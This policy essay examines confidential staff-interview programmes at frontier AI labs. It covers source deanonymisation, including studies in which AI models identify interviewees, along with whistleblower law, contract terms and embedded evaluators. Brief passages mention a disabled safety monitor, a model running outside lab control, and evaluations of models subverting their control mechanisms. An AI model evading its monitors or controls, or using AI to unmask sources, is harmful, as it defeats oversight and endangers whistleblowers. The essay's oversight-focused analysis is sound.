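Immunity is not the only motive for reporting, since about 42% of reports don't involve broken rules, according to AOPA, an association of pilots and aircraft owners. Still, an AI lab could offer its staff similar immunity for accidental breaches. The interviewers could not, because they have no say over whom the lab disciplines.

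### How colleagues recognise an unnamed source

Removing a name protects a pilot better than it protects the engineer. Hundreds of pilots may have used a taxiway with confusing markings, but perhaps only 12 people at the lab knew that the monitor was off. Suppose the lab has 1,000 staff and interviewers spoke to 60 of them, chosen at random, including her. If a manager can list both the people who knew and the people who gave interviews, there is about a 51% chance that hers is the only name on both lists. If the interviewers spoke to 120 people, the chance falls to about 25%, and if they spoke to everyone, all 12 remain under suspicion.

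The manager can compile the list of interviewees from calendars, room bookings and badge records. METR warns its own staff that displays outside meeting rooms show the titles of calendar events, and that rooms may not be soundproof. It also warns that a denial can reveal a secret by elimination. If a manager guesses the 11 other interviewees one by one and the interviewer truthfully says "no" each time, the manager learns that the engineer gave the answer. Interviewers therefore have to refuse to comment on every guess, including absurd ones.

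Phrasing can also reveal who someone is. The engineer may call the monitor by a nickname that only her team uses, so the interviewers should paraphrase her. AI has also made it much cheaper to identify people from what they say. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, with some details redacted. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) examined the 125 interviews with scientists and found 24 that mentioned published work. AI models with web search traced six of these to specific publications. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

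In several cases the interviewer's follow-up questions had drawn out the details that together identified the project. This is awkward for an interview programme, because follow-up questions are the main reason to hold interviews. Anthropic replied to Li that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that it considered the redaction a courtesy rather than a privacy safeguard. But the script for the general workforce interviews included an assurance that nothing people shared would be "personally attributed to you", so participants who heard it could reasonably have expected more protection.

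*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested whether AI models could identify interviewees, using 822 synthetic interviews based on real people whose identities were known. The best models identified 47–48% of them. The researchers then masked the names of people, places and organisations in a sample of the interviews that models had identified, and at least one model still identified the person in 85% of these. These rates probably exaggerate what an outsider could do with a typical engineer's interview, because the people in the test had linked to web pages about themselves. In Anthropic's 1,250 real interviews, the researchers could verify only 43 matches. However, a lab also holds years of its engineers' messages and code comments, and neither study tested how well a model could identify people using those.

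Before releasing a finding, interviewers can test it with the same technique by giving an AI model the draft and a staff directory and asking who the source is. Two of the five strongest configurations in Wen and Li's test used models with downloadable weights, so interviewers could run such a model on servers they control instead of sending the draft to a frontier lab.

### Defences and what they cost

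| Defence | What the interviewers would do about the June outage | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum group size | Publish it only if at least ten people could be the source | Secrets that few people know stay secret |
| Delay | Publish it after the next round | The lab may release another model in the meantime |
| Merging | Combine it with similar failures elsewhere | Readers cannot tell which lab has to fix what |
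| Records first | Cite the log instead of a person | It takes longer, and the log may not exist |
| Source approval | Let the engineer check the wording | She may remove something important |

A minimum group size protects a source only if the interviewers count the people the manager could still suspect. Twelve people knew about the outage, enough to meet a minimum of ten. But if the manager knows who gave interviews, on average fewer than two of the twelve, counting the engineer, remain under suspicion. The interviewers can make the finding vaguer so that it fits more people. "A safeguard failed in the spring" might fit 200 people, but a regulator can hardly check it.

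Interviewers need not delay urgent warnings. NASA sends urgent alerts before it finishes processing a report, and interviewers could likewise tell the lab immediately to check that all its monitors are running, then explain why a few months later.

METR merged its findings about four companies in its *Frontier Risk Report*. It first wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves before METR published the joint version. METR says that this removed interesting details that supported its main claims, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. The arrangement protected companies, but merging findings to protect individuals would remove the same kind of detail.

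Relying on records is usually the best way to protect a source. If a log shows a gap, the log is enough to support the finding without anyone's testimony. A narrow request for records can still expose a source, as it can in bank supervision. Interviewers can avoid this by requesting the same records before the first interview of every round, such as three months of logs from every monitor. Nobody can then use the request to work out what an interviewee said, but the interviewers have more sensitive data to guard.

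The engineer knows better than the interviewers which details could identify her, because she knows who else knew them. She should be able to veto those details, but not the conclusion. It is safest to agree on the wording before she leaves the interview, since every later call or message leaves another record of contact.

### When secrecy has to give way

Suppose the engineer instead says that a copy of an unreleased model is now running on servers the lab does not control. The interviewers cannot wait for the next round of interviews. But if they break a promise of secrecy without having warned her, they will lose the trust of everyone else at the lab.

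ASRS deals with this by announcing in advance what it does not protect. NASA tells people not to send it reports of accidents or of crimes such as hijacking, bomb threats and drug running. If it receives one anyway, it forwards the report with the name attached, to the accident investigators and the FAA for an accident, or to the Justice Department and the FAA for a crime.

Aviation can afford these exclusions because a plane crash is hard to hide and official investigators will look into it anyway. At an AI lab, a few employees may be the only people who know that a model has escaped. A programme that refused to protect them would lose the reports it most needs. It would do better to pass on the danger and withhold the name. The interviewers could announce three exceptions at the start of every interview:

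- If somebody is likely to die or suffer serious injury within days, we will tell the authorities about the danger.
- If an AI system is running outside the lab's control, or somebody is stealing its weights, we will do the same.
- If a court orders us to hand over our notes and we lose our appeal, we may have to identify you.

In the first two cases, the interviewers would tell the engineer before they contacted anyone, and would give her name only with her consent. They would also have to warn her that the authorities may work out who she is. If an agency goes straight to one server, the lab will be almost sure that somebody talked.

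The exceptions have to be narrow. An exception for "serious risks" would cover most of what the programme asks about, and staff would rightly consider the promise of confidentiality worthless. Employees should be able to describe a case hypothetically and ask whether an exception applies before they give details. Some people will still keep quiet, which is a real loss, but if the rules are not settled beforehand, interviewers will have to improvise them in an emergency and staff will not know what to expect.

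Past violations are harder to handle. ASRS passes on reports of any crime, but if interviewers did the same, few engineers would admit to breaking a rule that might also be a law. Unless the law requires a report, it is probably better not to pass on past violations and to try to establish them from records instead.

### Who can get at the notes

Interview notes can reveal who spoke, which the lab must not learn, and how the lab's models work, which its competitors must not learn. A lab may reasonably ask to check the notes for trade secrets, but letting it read them would expose the sources. The interviewers can avoid this conflict by leaving technical details out of the notes wherever possible and letting the lab check only the draft findings. If a technical detail is essential, they can store it in a separate file that does not show who supplied it.

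METR's precautions for protecting labs' secrets would also protect sources' names. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, refers to unreleased models by codenames such as "playful-panda", and restricts the most sensitive material to people on the project. New staff practise deflecting sensitive questions in mock conversations. METR also logs slips and near misses to learn from careless remarks even when nothing leaked. Interviewers at a lab also need a rule against keeping notes about sources on laptops supplied by the lab, such as those Anthropic gave METR's team.

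Encryption and codenames do not help against a court order. The law keeps bank examination findings secret, but a private interview programme would not automatically have that protection. Medical researchers in the United States have stronger protection through the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Certificate of Confidentiality. *Privacy Protection*, from NIH's institute for neurological disorders (NINDS), explains that the certificate allows researchers to refuse to identify participants in any civil, criminal, administrative or legislative proceeding. Since 2017, NIH-funded studies that meet certain criteria have received a certificate automatically. Columbia University's Teachers College notes that researchers must tell participants about the protection and its exceptions.

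Certificates are meant for information that could damage a person's reputation or employability, such as the engineer's statement. Studies without federal funding can apply, but approval is at NIH's discretion and the research must relate to its mission. Interviews about AI monitoring would not fit that mission easily, and a programme that reports findings to a regulator may not count as research. Congress could create a similar certificate for safety interviews. Until it does, interviewers should not imply that they have one.

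If a federal agency held the interviews, the public could also request the notes under the Freedom of Information Act. NASA withholds the identities of people who file reports with it under the act's exemptions for personal privacy and internal deliberations. An agency that interviewed lab staff could try the same, but a requester might still obtain the rest of the notes, and their content alone can identify a source.

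The most reliable protection is to have nothing to hand over, so a programme can delete names and raw notes on a fixed date after each round, keeping only the findings and the records that support them. It has to set the date in advance and suspend deletion if a legal demand arrives, because destroying evidence after that can be a crime. Once the notes are deleted, though, the interviewers can't check what an engineer said if the lab later disputes a finding, which is another reason to base findings on records.

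### Findings that nobody acts on

A finding can get through all these steps and still change nothing. When Silicon Valley Bank failed on March 10, 2023, after a run by its depositors, it had 31 unaddressed supervisory warnings, three times the average for similar banks (Federal Reserve, 2023). The Federal Reserve, which had supervised the bank, concluded that its supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was and had not done enough to make it fix the problems they did find.

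The Federal Reserve lists the 31 findings by date and subject. Six had been open since November 2021 and concerned liquidity, the bank's ability to meet withdrawals. One concerned its modelling of interest rate risk, and about a dozen concerned information technology and data security. In testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023), a critic complained that examiners had neither ranked their findings nor focused them properly on the financial risks that sank the bank. The list supports the complaint about focus, since only seven of the 31 findings were directly about those risks.

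Supervisors were also slow to escalate. In late 2021 a new team considered rating the bank's governance as deficient. It held back because the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only months before, and supervisors thought they did not yet have enough evidence to reverse that rating. Supervisors issued the downgrade in August 2022. A rating that low normally leads to a memorandum of understanding, which is an informal enforcement action, but the memorandum was still in draft when the bank failed seven months later.

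Interviews helped to explain the delay. Federal Reserve staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. No formal policy required this, so the reviewers could not have learned it from written rules. But the staff had an interest in blaming a change of culture for their inaction. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the report by the Federal Reserve's inspector general was more critical of the supervisory staff and did not blame a less assertive culture. To show which account was right, the reviewers needed evidence beyond what staff told them, such as drafts of findings that managers had rejected.

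An interview programme would have even less power than the Federal Reserve, but its findings could still be useful. ASRS cannot order anyone to fix anything, yet after its 2023 alert about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport, the airport said it would repaint the markings, enlarge them and move them closer to the runway. However, that repair was cheap and nobody disputed the problem, whereas a lab may resist a finding that would delay a release.

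Interviewers can make inaction harder by agreeing on the consequences of findings before the first round. They could rank findings by danger and give each one a deadline and a responsible person at the lab. They could send a serious finding to the board if it is still open after one further round, and to a regulator if it is still open after two. Escalation would be automatic, so nobody would have to decide whether the evidence was strong enough to justify embarrassing the lab or contradicting an earlier team.

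Interviewers should tell interviewees what happened to earlier findings, as far as they can without exposing anyone. If an engineer took a risk to report an outage in June and hears in September that nobody has looked into it, she is unlikely to mention the next one.

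## What the law protects and what it leaves open

Whistleblower laws usually protect people who give certain kinds of information to certain recipients, and legislators rarely had outside interviewers in mind when they wrote them. An engineer who tells an outside interviewer that a safety monitor was off for a week may therefore have no legal protection, even if the law would have protected her for telling California's attorney general the same thing.

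### Three Supreme Court rulings

In *Crawford v. Nashville* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the law protects an employee who reports sexual harassment in answer to an employer's question. A school district was looking into rumours about a manager, and a personnel officer asked Vicky Crawford whether she had seen inappropriate behaviour. She described several instances of sexual harassment, and the district dismissed her soon afterwards. The district argued that the law protected only employees who complained on their own initiative, but the Court saw no sense in protecting an employee who volunteers a report and not one who gives the same report when asked.

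The ruling is encouraging but narrow. It interprets a federal law on workplace discrimination, in a case where the employer ran the inquiry. A lab employee who tells an outsider about a skipped safety test could cite the Court's reasoning, but would first need a law that covers safety tests.

*Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018) shows how strictly courts can read a statute's list of recipients for protected reports. Paul Somers, a vice-president at a property company, reported suspected securities violations to senior management, and the company dismissed him. The Dodd-Frank Act defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the SEC. Somers had not done so, and the Supreme Court held unanimously that the act's ban on retaliation did not protect him. Reporting only to an outside evaluator would probably not have protected him either.

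The third ruling, *Murray v. UBS* (2024), is about what employees must prove once a law covers them. Trevor Murray, a research strategist at the bank UBS, told his supervisor that traders were pressing him to skew his reports, and UBS dismissed him in 2012. He sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which covers fraud at publicly traded companies. The Court held unanimously that he had to prove only that his report to his supervisor contributed to his dismissal, not that UBS intended to retaliate. UBS could still win by showing that it would have dismissed him anyway. The ruling makes such cases easier for employees to win, but it came 12 years after Murray's dismissal and did not end his case.

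Interviewees benefit from that easier standard only if a law covers both the subject of their answer and the person who asked the question.

### California's two laws

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to a government agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate it. The section also covers information given to "any public body conducting an investigation, hearing, or inquiry", according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. An employee who answers a state official's questions about a violation should therefore be protected without filing anything. But the section does not cover contractors, or warnings about dangers that don't involve breaking the law.

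SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI, partly fills the second gap by making some of a lab's safety promises legally binding. A large developer must follow its published safety framework and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an employee who reports a breach of these duties is reporting a violation of the law. For example, if a lab's risk report wrongly states that a monitor covered all internal use, an engineer who knows this is false can report it to the attorney general. However, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, late amendments exempted false statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. An honest mistake in a risk report might therefore break no law, though the engineer is still protected if they had reasonable cause to believe that it did.

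SB 53 also protects a smaller group, "covered employees", when they warn of a danger that doesn't involve breaking the law. These employees are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Theft of model weights can count as such an incident, so the group might include everyone who works on information security, but a court could limit it to the safety team.

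The danger must also qualify as a catastrophic risk, as defined in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model would also have to give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control. An employee worried about an odd test result can hardly tell whether the danger meets the casualty threshold.

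The law's list of recipients leaves out private interviewers. According to the statute's text on FindLaw, covered employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate the problem. An official from the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would probably count as a federal authority. An evaluator from METR would not count as a covered employee, even with a desk and a laptop at the lab. CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit* (2026) lists assisting in an investigation as a protected activity, but given the list of recipients, a court would probably limit that to official investigations and the lab's own.

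Contractors have less protection than employees. The Assembly committee lists the removal of contractors from the whistleblower provisions among the amendments, and *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late changes weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. Staff of outside evaluation organisations have no protection from retaliation by the lab they evaluate. The law also applies only to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to have done so, perhaps partly because other labs publish little about training.

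SB 53 requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal channel. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made a report. It must share reports and responses with officers and directors at least quarterly, except with any whom the report accuses, according to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that employers must also give staff written notice of their rights every year and have them acknowledge it. Interviewers could repeat AIWI's 2025 question about whether staff know their company's policy, to see whether the notices have helped.

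The law does not explicitly stop a company from trying to identify someone who reports anonymously through the channel. Staff may use the channel if they believe in good faith that their concern is valid, but the ban on retaliation protects them only if they also have reasonable cause. Somebody could therefore use the channel correctly, be identified and have no claim if the company retaliates.

An employee who has a claim can ask a court for an injunction. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove that it would have acted the same way without it. California law also allows employees who win to recover attorney's fees. The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is 0.002% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer. The threat of a lawsuit is therefore a much stronger deterrent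 than the fine.

### New York and the federal bill

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiations that watered it down, according to Fisher Phillips' *New Laws for New York Employers in the New Year*. Like the frontier AI laws of California and Illinois, it deals with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's older, general whistleblower law is more useful to an interviewee. It covers contractors as well as employees, and protects warnings of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the danger is to one person. The law covers warnings given to a supervisor or a public body, and answers to a public body's questions, but a private interviewer is neither a supervisor nor a public body.

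Federal law protects private-sector employees mainly when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), a bill that three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced in May 2025, would add protection for AI. It covers current and former employees and contractors who report:

- a security lapse that could let somebody steal advanced AI;
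- a violation of federal law in developing, deploying or using AI;
- a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger that AI poses to public health, public safety or national security.

The bill would also protect somebody who only answers questions, because it covers "testifying in, or assisting in" an investigation by Congress, the Justice Department, or a regulatory or law enforcement agency. But the bill might not cover the interviews Wasil and colleagues proposed if the Center for AI Standards and Innovation conducted them, because the center does not regulate anyone. A court might also decide that a routine quarterly interview, without any suspicion of wrongdoing, is not an investigation. Congress could settle both points by naming the interviewing agency and its interviews in the bill.

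Another clause of the bill might protect reports to embedded evaluators. It covers reports to anyone "working for the employer" who the employee reasonably believes has authority to investigate the misconduct. A lab could formally give evaluators that authority, but they would still have to count as working for the lab, and accepting that description would make them look less independent.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but identify several gaps. A company could defend itself by claiming that it responded appropriately to a danger, even if its response was cosmetic. The bill also leaves out violations of state law, so an employee who reported a breach of SB 53 might have no federal protection. And it leaves out the staff of evaluation organisations, whom the lab does not employ. Gitau and colleagues would extend it to anyone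 whom a lab has given access, under a written agreement, to a non-public system or related safety information. This would protect the interviewers, but the bill would also have to name interviewers as recipients of disclosures to protect the people who talk to them.

The bill went to the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions. In support, 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). In June 2026, Senators Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence act (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). This gave the protections a better chance of becoming law, since Congress passes a defence act every year. By mid-October the House had passed its version of the act, but the Senate's had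 only got through committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*). A separate House bill would protect people who disclose wrongdoing at any company under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction (Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky, 2026, *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers*).

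### The European directive

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires member states to protect people who report breaches of certain EU laws, which have included the AI Act since August 2026. The directive covers former employees, contractors, suppliers' staff and job applicants. Unlike SB 53, it also covers family members. An employer that punishes somebody after a report has to prove that it had another reason. The directive also protects people who go public if the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent.

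European law also offers a way to protect interviewees that American law lacks. The directive lets a company appoint an outside organisation to run its internal reporting channel, and a report can be oral. A lab could therefore make the interviewers part of its channel, and an employee's answer about a breach of the AI Act would probably count as a report. The interviewers would then have a legal duty, in addition to their own promise, to keep the employee's identity confidential. They would also have to acknowledge each report within seven days and give feedback within three months, a deadline that would suit quarterly rounds.

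The directive would help few of the people interviewers most want to talk to. An engineer in San Francisco with a California employment contract could hardly rely on it if the lab dismissed her. Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, outside the EU. The directive also would not cover an answer that reveals a serious danger but no breach of EU law.

### The same answer to four people

If the engineer reports the monitor outage, and the outage involves a violation or danger that the relevant law covers, her protection still depends on whom she tells.

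| Who hears it | California | New York's general law | Federal bill, if enacted | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Protected | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| Embedded evaluator | Probably not | Probably not | Perhaps, if the lab authorises the evaluator to investigate | Probably, if the lab makes the evaluator part of its reporting channel |
| Nonprofit | No | No | No | Only if she meets the conditions for going public |
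| Journalist | No | No | No | Only if she meets the conditions for going public |

The table overstates the protection for interviews in general, because many useful answers reveal no violation or serious danger. A researcher might expect the next model to be much more capable, or a tester might have felt rushed before a launch. Neither is reporting anything illegal, so a lab might be able to punish them for these answers without breaking any whistleblower law, even if the interviewer was a federal official. A law for interview programmes would have to protect people for taking part, whatever they said in good faith.

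### Contracts, shares and visas

Staff may also have signed confidentiality agreements, and a broad agreement covers most of what an interviewer would ask about. SB 53 bans contracts that stop covered employees from making the disclosures it protects, and the federal bill would stop labs from using contracts to take away employees' rights under the bill. But a lab can still forbid its staff to talk to an evaluator or a nonprofit. Even if a clause is unenforceable, employees who are unsure of their rights may keep quiet to avoid a dispute.

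Trade secret law creates a similar problem. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. This doesn't cover disclosures to a private evaluator unless the evaluator is a lawyer. If the lab has agreed to the interview, the employee is speaking with the owner's consent, which solves most of the problem.

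Shares are often the strongest reason to stay silent. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data that put median pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, of which 44–57% was equity. The federal bill offers double back pay but does not mention equity, and courts have not settled whether unvested shares count as back pay. Suppose an engineer receives half of that $557,000 in cash, is out of work for a year, and loses $2 million in unvested shares. Double back pay on the cash alone comes to $557,000, about a quarter of her loss. She could claim the rest as damages, but with no guarantee of winning.

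Employees on work visas may lose their right to stay in the country along with their job. Someone on an H-1B visa usually has up to 60 days after dismissal to find another sponsor, change status or leave, and no court will decide a retaliation claim that quickly. Gitau and colleagues recommend treating withdrawal of sponsorship as retaliation and letting the employee stay and work while the complaint is pending.

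### The OpenAI exit agreements

These pressures became public in May 2024, when journalists revealed that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign. Sayidali and colleagues recount that he had nearly $2 million in vested equity at stake. OpenAI backed down after the press coverage. It said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity, but an employee deciding whether to sign could not have counted on that.

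In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. SB 53 has since dealt with part of the second complaint for some employees in California.

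In November 2025, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it no longer used non-disparagement clauses, except where it and an employee had agreed not to disparage each other. It still had confidentiality clauses that could restrict some public disclosures, with exceptions for reports to regulators and internal reports. Its whistleblowing policy covered pressure to compromise safety standards, as well as credible safety concerns about conduct that broke no specific policy. The policy covered more than most of the laws above do, and its scope was close to what interviewers want to ask about.

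The policy was more restrictive about who could speak and to whom. OpenAI listed current employees and contractors as protected from retaliation, but not former employees or people who assist a whistleblower. It said that reports to outsiders were fully protected, but its explanation mentioned only government agencies that enforce laws. It also said that staff could report to an "external/independent third party". A lab whose policy has such a category could add interviewers to it without changing much else.

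xAI said it protected external reports only if they went to a competent regulator. According to answers from July 2025, which the Future of Life Institute also published, xAI's whistleblowing staff needed management's approval to open an investigation, and the policy did not allow anonymous reports. By November the company had changed both rules, so labs can evidently improve their policies quickly. Anthropic's policy was not yet public in November. Google DeepMind pointed to Google's public code of conduct and several internal policies.

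A policy is hard to test from outside. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and colleagues with concerns of their own may assume she was dismissed for speaking up. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, cites later dismissals at OpenAI to argue that letting labs police themselves is dangerous.

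### Two models from other industries

The SEC's Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating with the agency about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies even if nobody has reported anything yet. In 2015, in its first case under the rule, the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 for requiring witnesses in internal investigations to sign a statement warning that the company could discipline them for discussing the interview without its legal department's permission. The SEC did not need to find that the statement had stopped anyone from coming forward.

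A similar rule for AI would stop a lab from telling its staff to check with the legal department before speaking to an interviewer. Gitau and colleagues propose adding such a rule to the federal bill. The rule would apply only to reports the bill protects, so interviews with private evaluators would need a separate rule.

Workplace inspections are a closer model because the inspector starts the conversation. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 lets federal inspectors question employees privately, even if the employee has not filed a complaint and does not suspect a violation. The employer has no right to send a manager or lawyer to an interview with an ordinary employee, though it may have a representative present when the inspector interviews a manager.

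The act is a poorer model for dealing with retaliation. An employee has only 30 days to complain, and only the Labor Department can take the employer to court. Mine safety law is better because a miner whose retaliation complaint is not frivolous can return to work while the case continues. A lab employee with unvested shares or a work visa would benefit even more from such a rule.

### Terms for an interview agreement

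Until the law covers private interviews, a contract between the lab and the interviewers can provide most of the protection. In plain words, it could read:

1. Employees, former employees and contractors may tell the interviewers anything about the safety of our AI, except the technical details on the attached list. We will not use any confidentiality or non-disparagement agreement against them for this.
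2. We will not punish anyone for giving an interview, refusing one, or saying something there in good faith. Punishment includes cancelling shares, blocking their sale and withdrawing support for a visa.
3. We will not try to find out who gave an interview or what they said. We will not search calendars, badge records or devices for this purpose, or ask staff about it.
4. Interviewees may bring a lawyer of their choice. We will pay into a legal fund that somebody else runs, and we will not learn who uses it.
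5. If we dismiss or penalise somebody within 90 days of an interview, we must prove that we would have done so anyway. Until a court or arbitrator decides, the person stays employed, with full pay and vesting.
6. If we lose, we will offer the person their job back and pay twice their lost salary, the full value of any lost shares, and their legal costs.
7. Every interviewee can enforce these terms against us directly, even after leaving the company or after the interviews have ended. Nothing here limits anyone's right to speak to a regulator.

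The lab and the interviewers sign the contract, so without the last term an employee might have no right to sue, and the interviewers might not want to sue a company whose permission they need for the next round of interviews. The second term also protects employees who refuse to take part, so that a manager cannot press staff to participate and praise the company.

The 90 days in the fifth term come from California's SB 497, which presumes that punishment within 90 days after a protected report is retaliation. The term would affect few dismissals, though a lab might object that it could no longer dismiss anybody without a legal battle. If a lab has 1,000 staff, dismisses 30 a year and has 60 randomly chosen employees interviewed each quarter, only about two of those dismissals would fall within 90 days of an interview. The lab would have to justify those two, which should not be difficult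 with good records.

The third term is the hardest to enforce. A lab needs badge records and device logs to catch thieves, so it cannot stop collecting them, and an investigator looking for a leak might come across evidence of an interview. The contract could require the lab to log every search of these records and the reason for it, and to let the interviewers inspect the log.

The third and fifth terms also conflict. If the lab does not know who gave an interview, it can use that as a defense against a retaliation claim, and the employee has to reveal the interview to make the claim. Interviewers can't remove this conflict, but they can give each interviewee a dated receipt, much as NASA returns the strip with the reporter's name. The receipt would prove that the interview took place without revealing what the person said. The employee's lawyer should keep it, since someone who found it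 in the employee's desk could identify them as an interviewee.

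## Who conducts the interviews and how they stay independent

A contract with the lab protects interviewees only if the interviewing organisation would enforce it even at the risk of losing access to the lab. Four kinds of organisation could conduct the interviews.

| Interviewer | Access | Authority | Trust among staff | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency | Whatever the law provides | Can punish obstruction, if Congress gives it the power | Probably low | Hard to hire on government pay |
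| Embedded evaluator | Close to that of the lab's own staff, for as long as the lab allows it | Can publish, but cannot compel answers | Mixed: a familiar face, but management's guest | High on AI |
| Audit firm | Whatever the contract allows | Can refuse to sign off | Probably low, since the lab pays it | High on procedures and records, lower on AI |
| Nonprofit that staff trust | Whatever staff choose to tell it | None | High | Varies, and it cannot check answers against records |

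One advantage of government interviewers is that several whistleblower laws protect employees who answer a public body's questions but not those who tell a private interviewer the same thing. However, staff may not want to talk to an official, since none of AIWI's early respondents were confident that the government would understand or act on a concern.

The organisations could divide the work. A nonprofit could conduct the interviews and pass on the claims without the names. An embedded evaluator could then check the claims against the lab's records, and an agency could step in if the lab refused to hand those records over. This would use the strengths of each organisation, but every handover either loses detail or gives another person information that could identify the source.

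### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Embedded evaluators are the only ones of the four that labs have recently let in on a large scale, and their terms have improved. METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR had no right to share its findings outside the labs, and the work was neither an audit nor meaningful oversight.

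In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access to internal tools roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Sizov reports the main terms:

- Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.
- METR publishes its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them.
- Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures.
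- METR can state publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, provided it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

The first term matters most for interviews. An employee who talks to METR is doing what the company asked, which makes it awkward for a manager to object. But employees with complaints need to know before they speak whether METR would keep those complaints from management, and they can't learn that from encouragement alone.

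Anthropic also uses SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. It says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator that works by voluntary agreement cannot be fully independent operationally, because it needs the lab's permission to do its work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic is also in early talks with Hugging Face, whose policy chief, Irene Solaiman, argues that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Interviews are harder to repeat than software tests, so fixed questions matter even more in an interview programme than in a benchmark.

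OpenAI followed on November 16 with agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for discussions with employees, dispute resolution, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

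Two embedded assessment pilots have narrow scopes. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month investigation by six people into whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or control mechanisms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests. An engineer worried about something else, such as access rules for contractors, might find that no assessor is responsible for hearing that concern.

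Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised employee-level access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but welcomes the choice of assessors and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them. Apollo did obtain the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, and every interviewer should ask for the same right. If a lab then keeps interviewers away from a department, they can at least tell readers.

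### What Washington has proposed

In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start work before they have a common standard to audit against. Because the companies hire the auditors themselves, an auditor who depends on a client for the next contract has a reason to please it.

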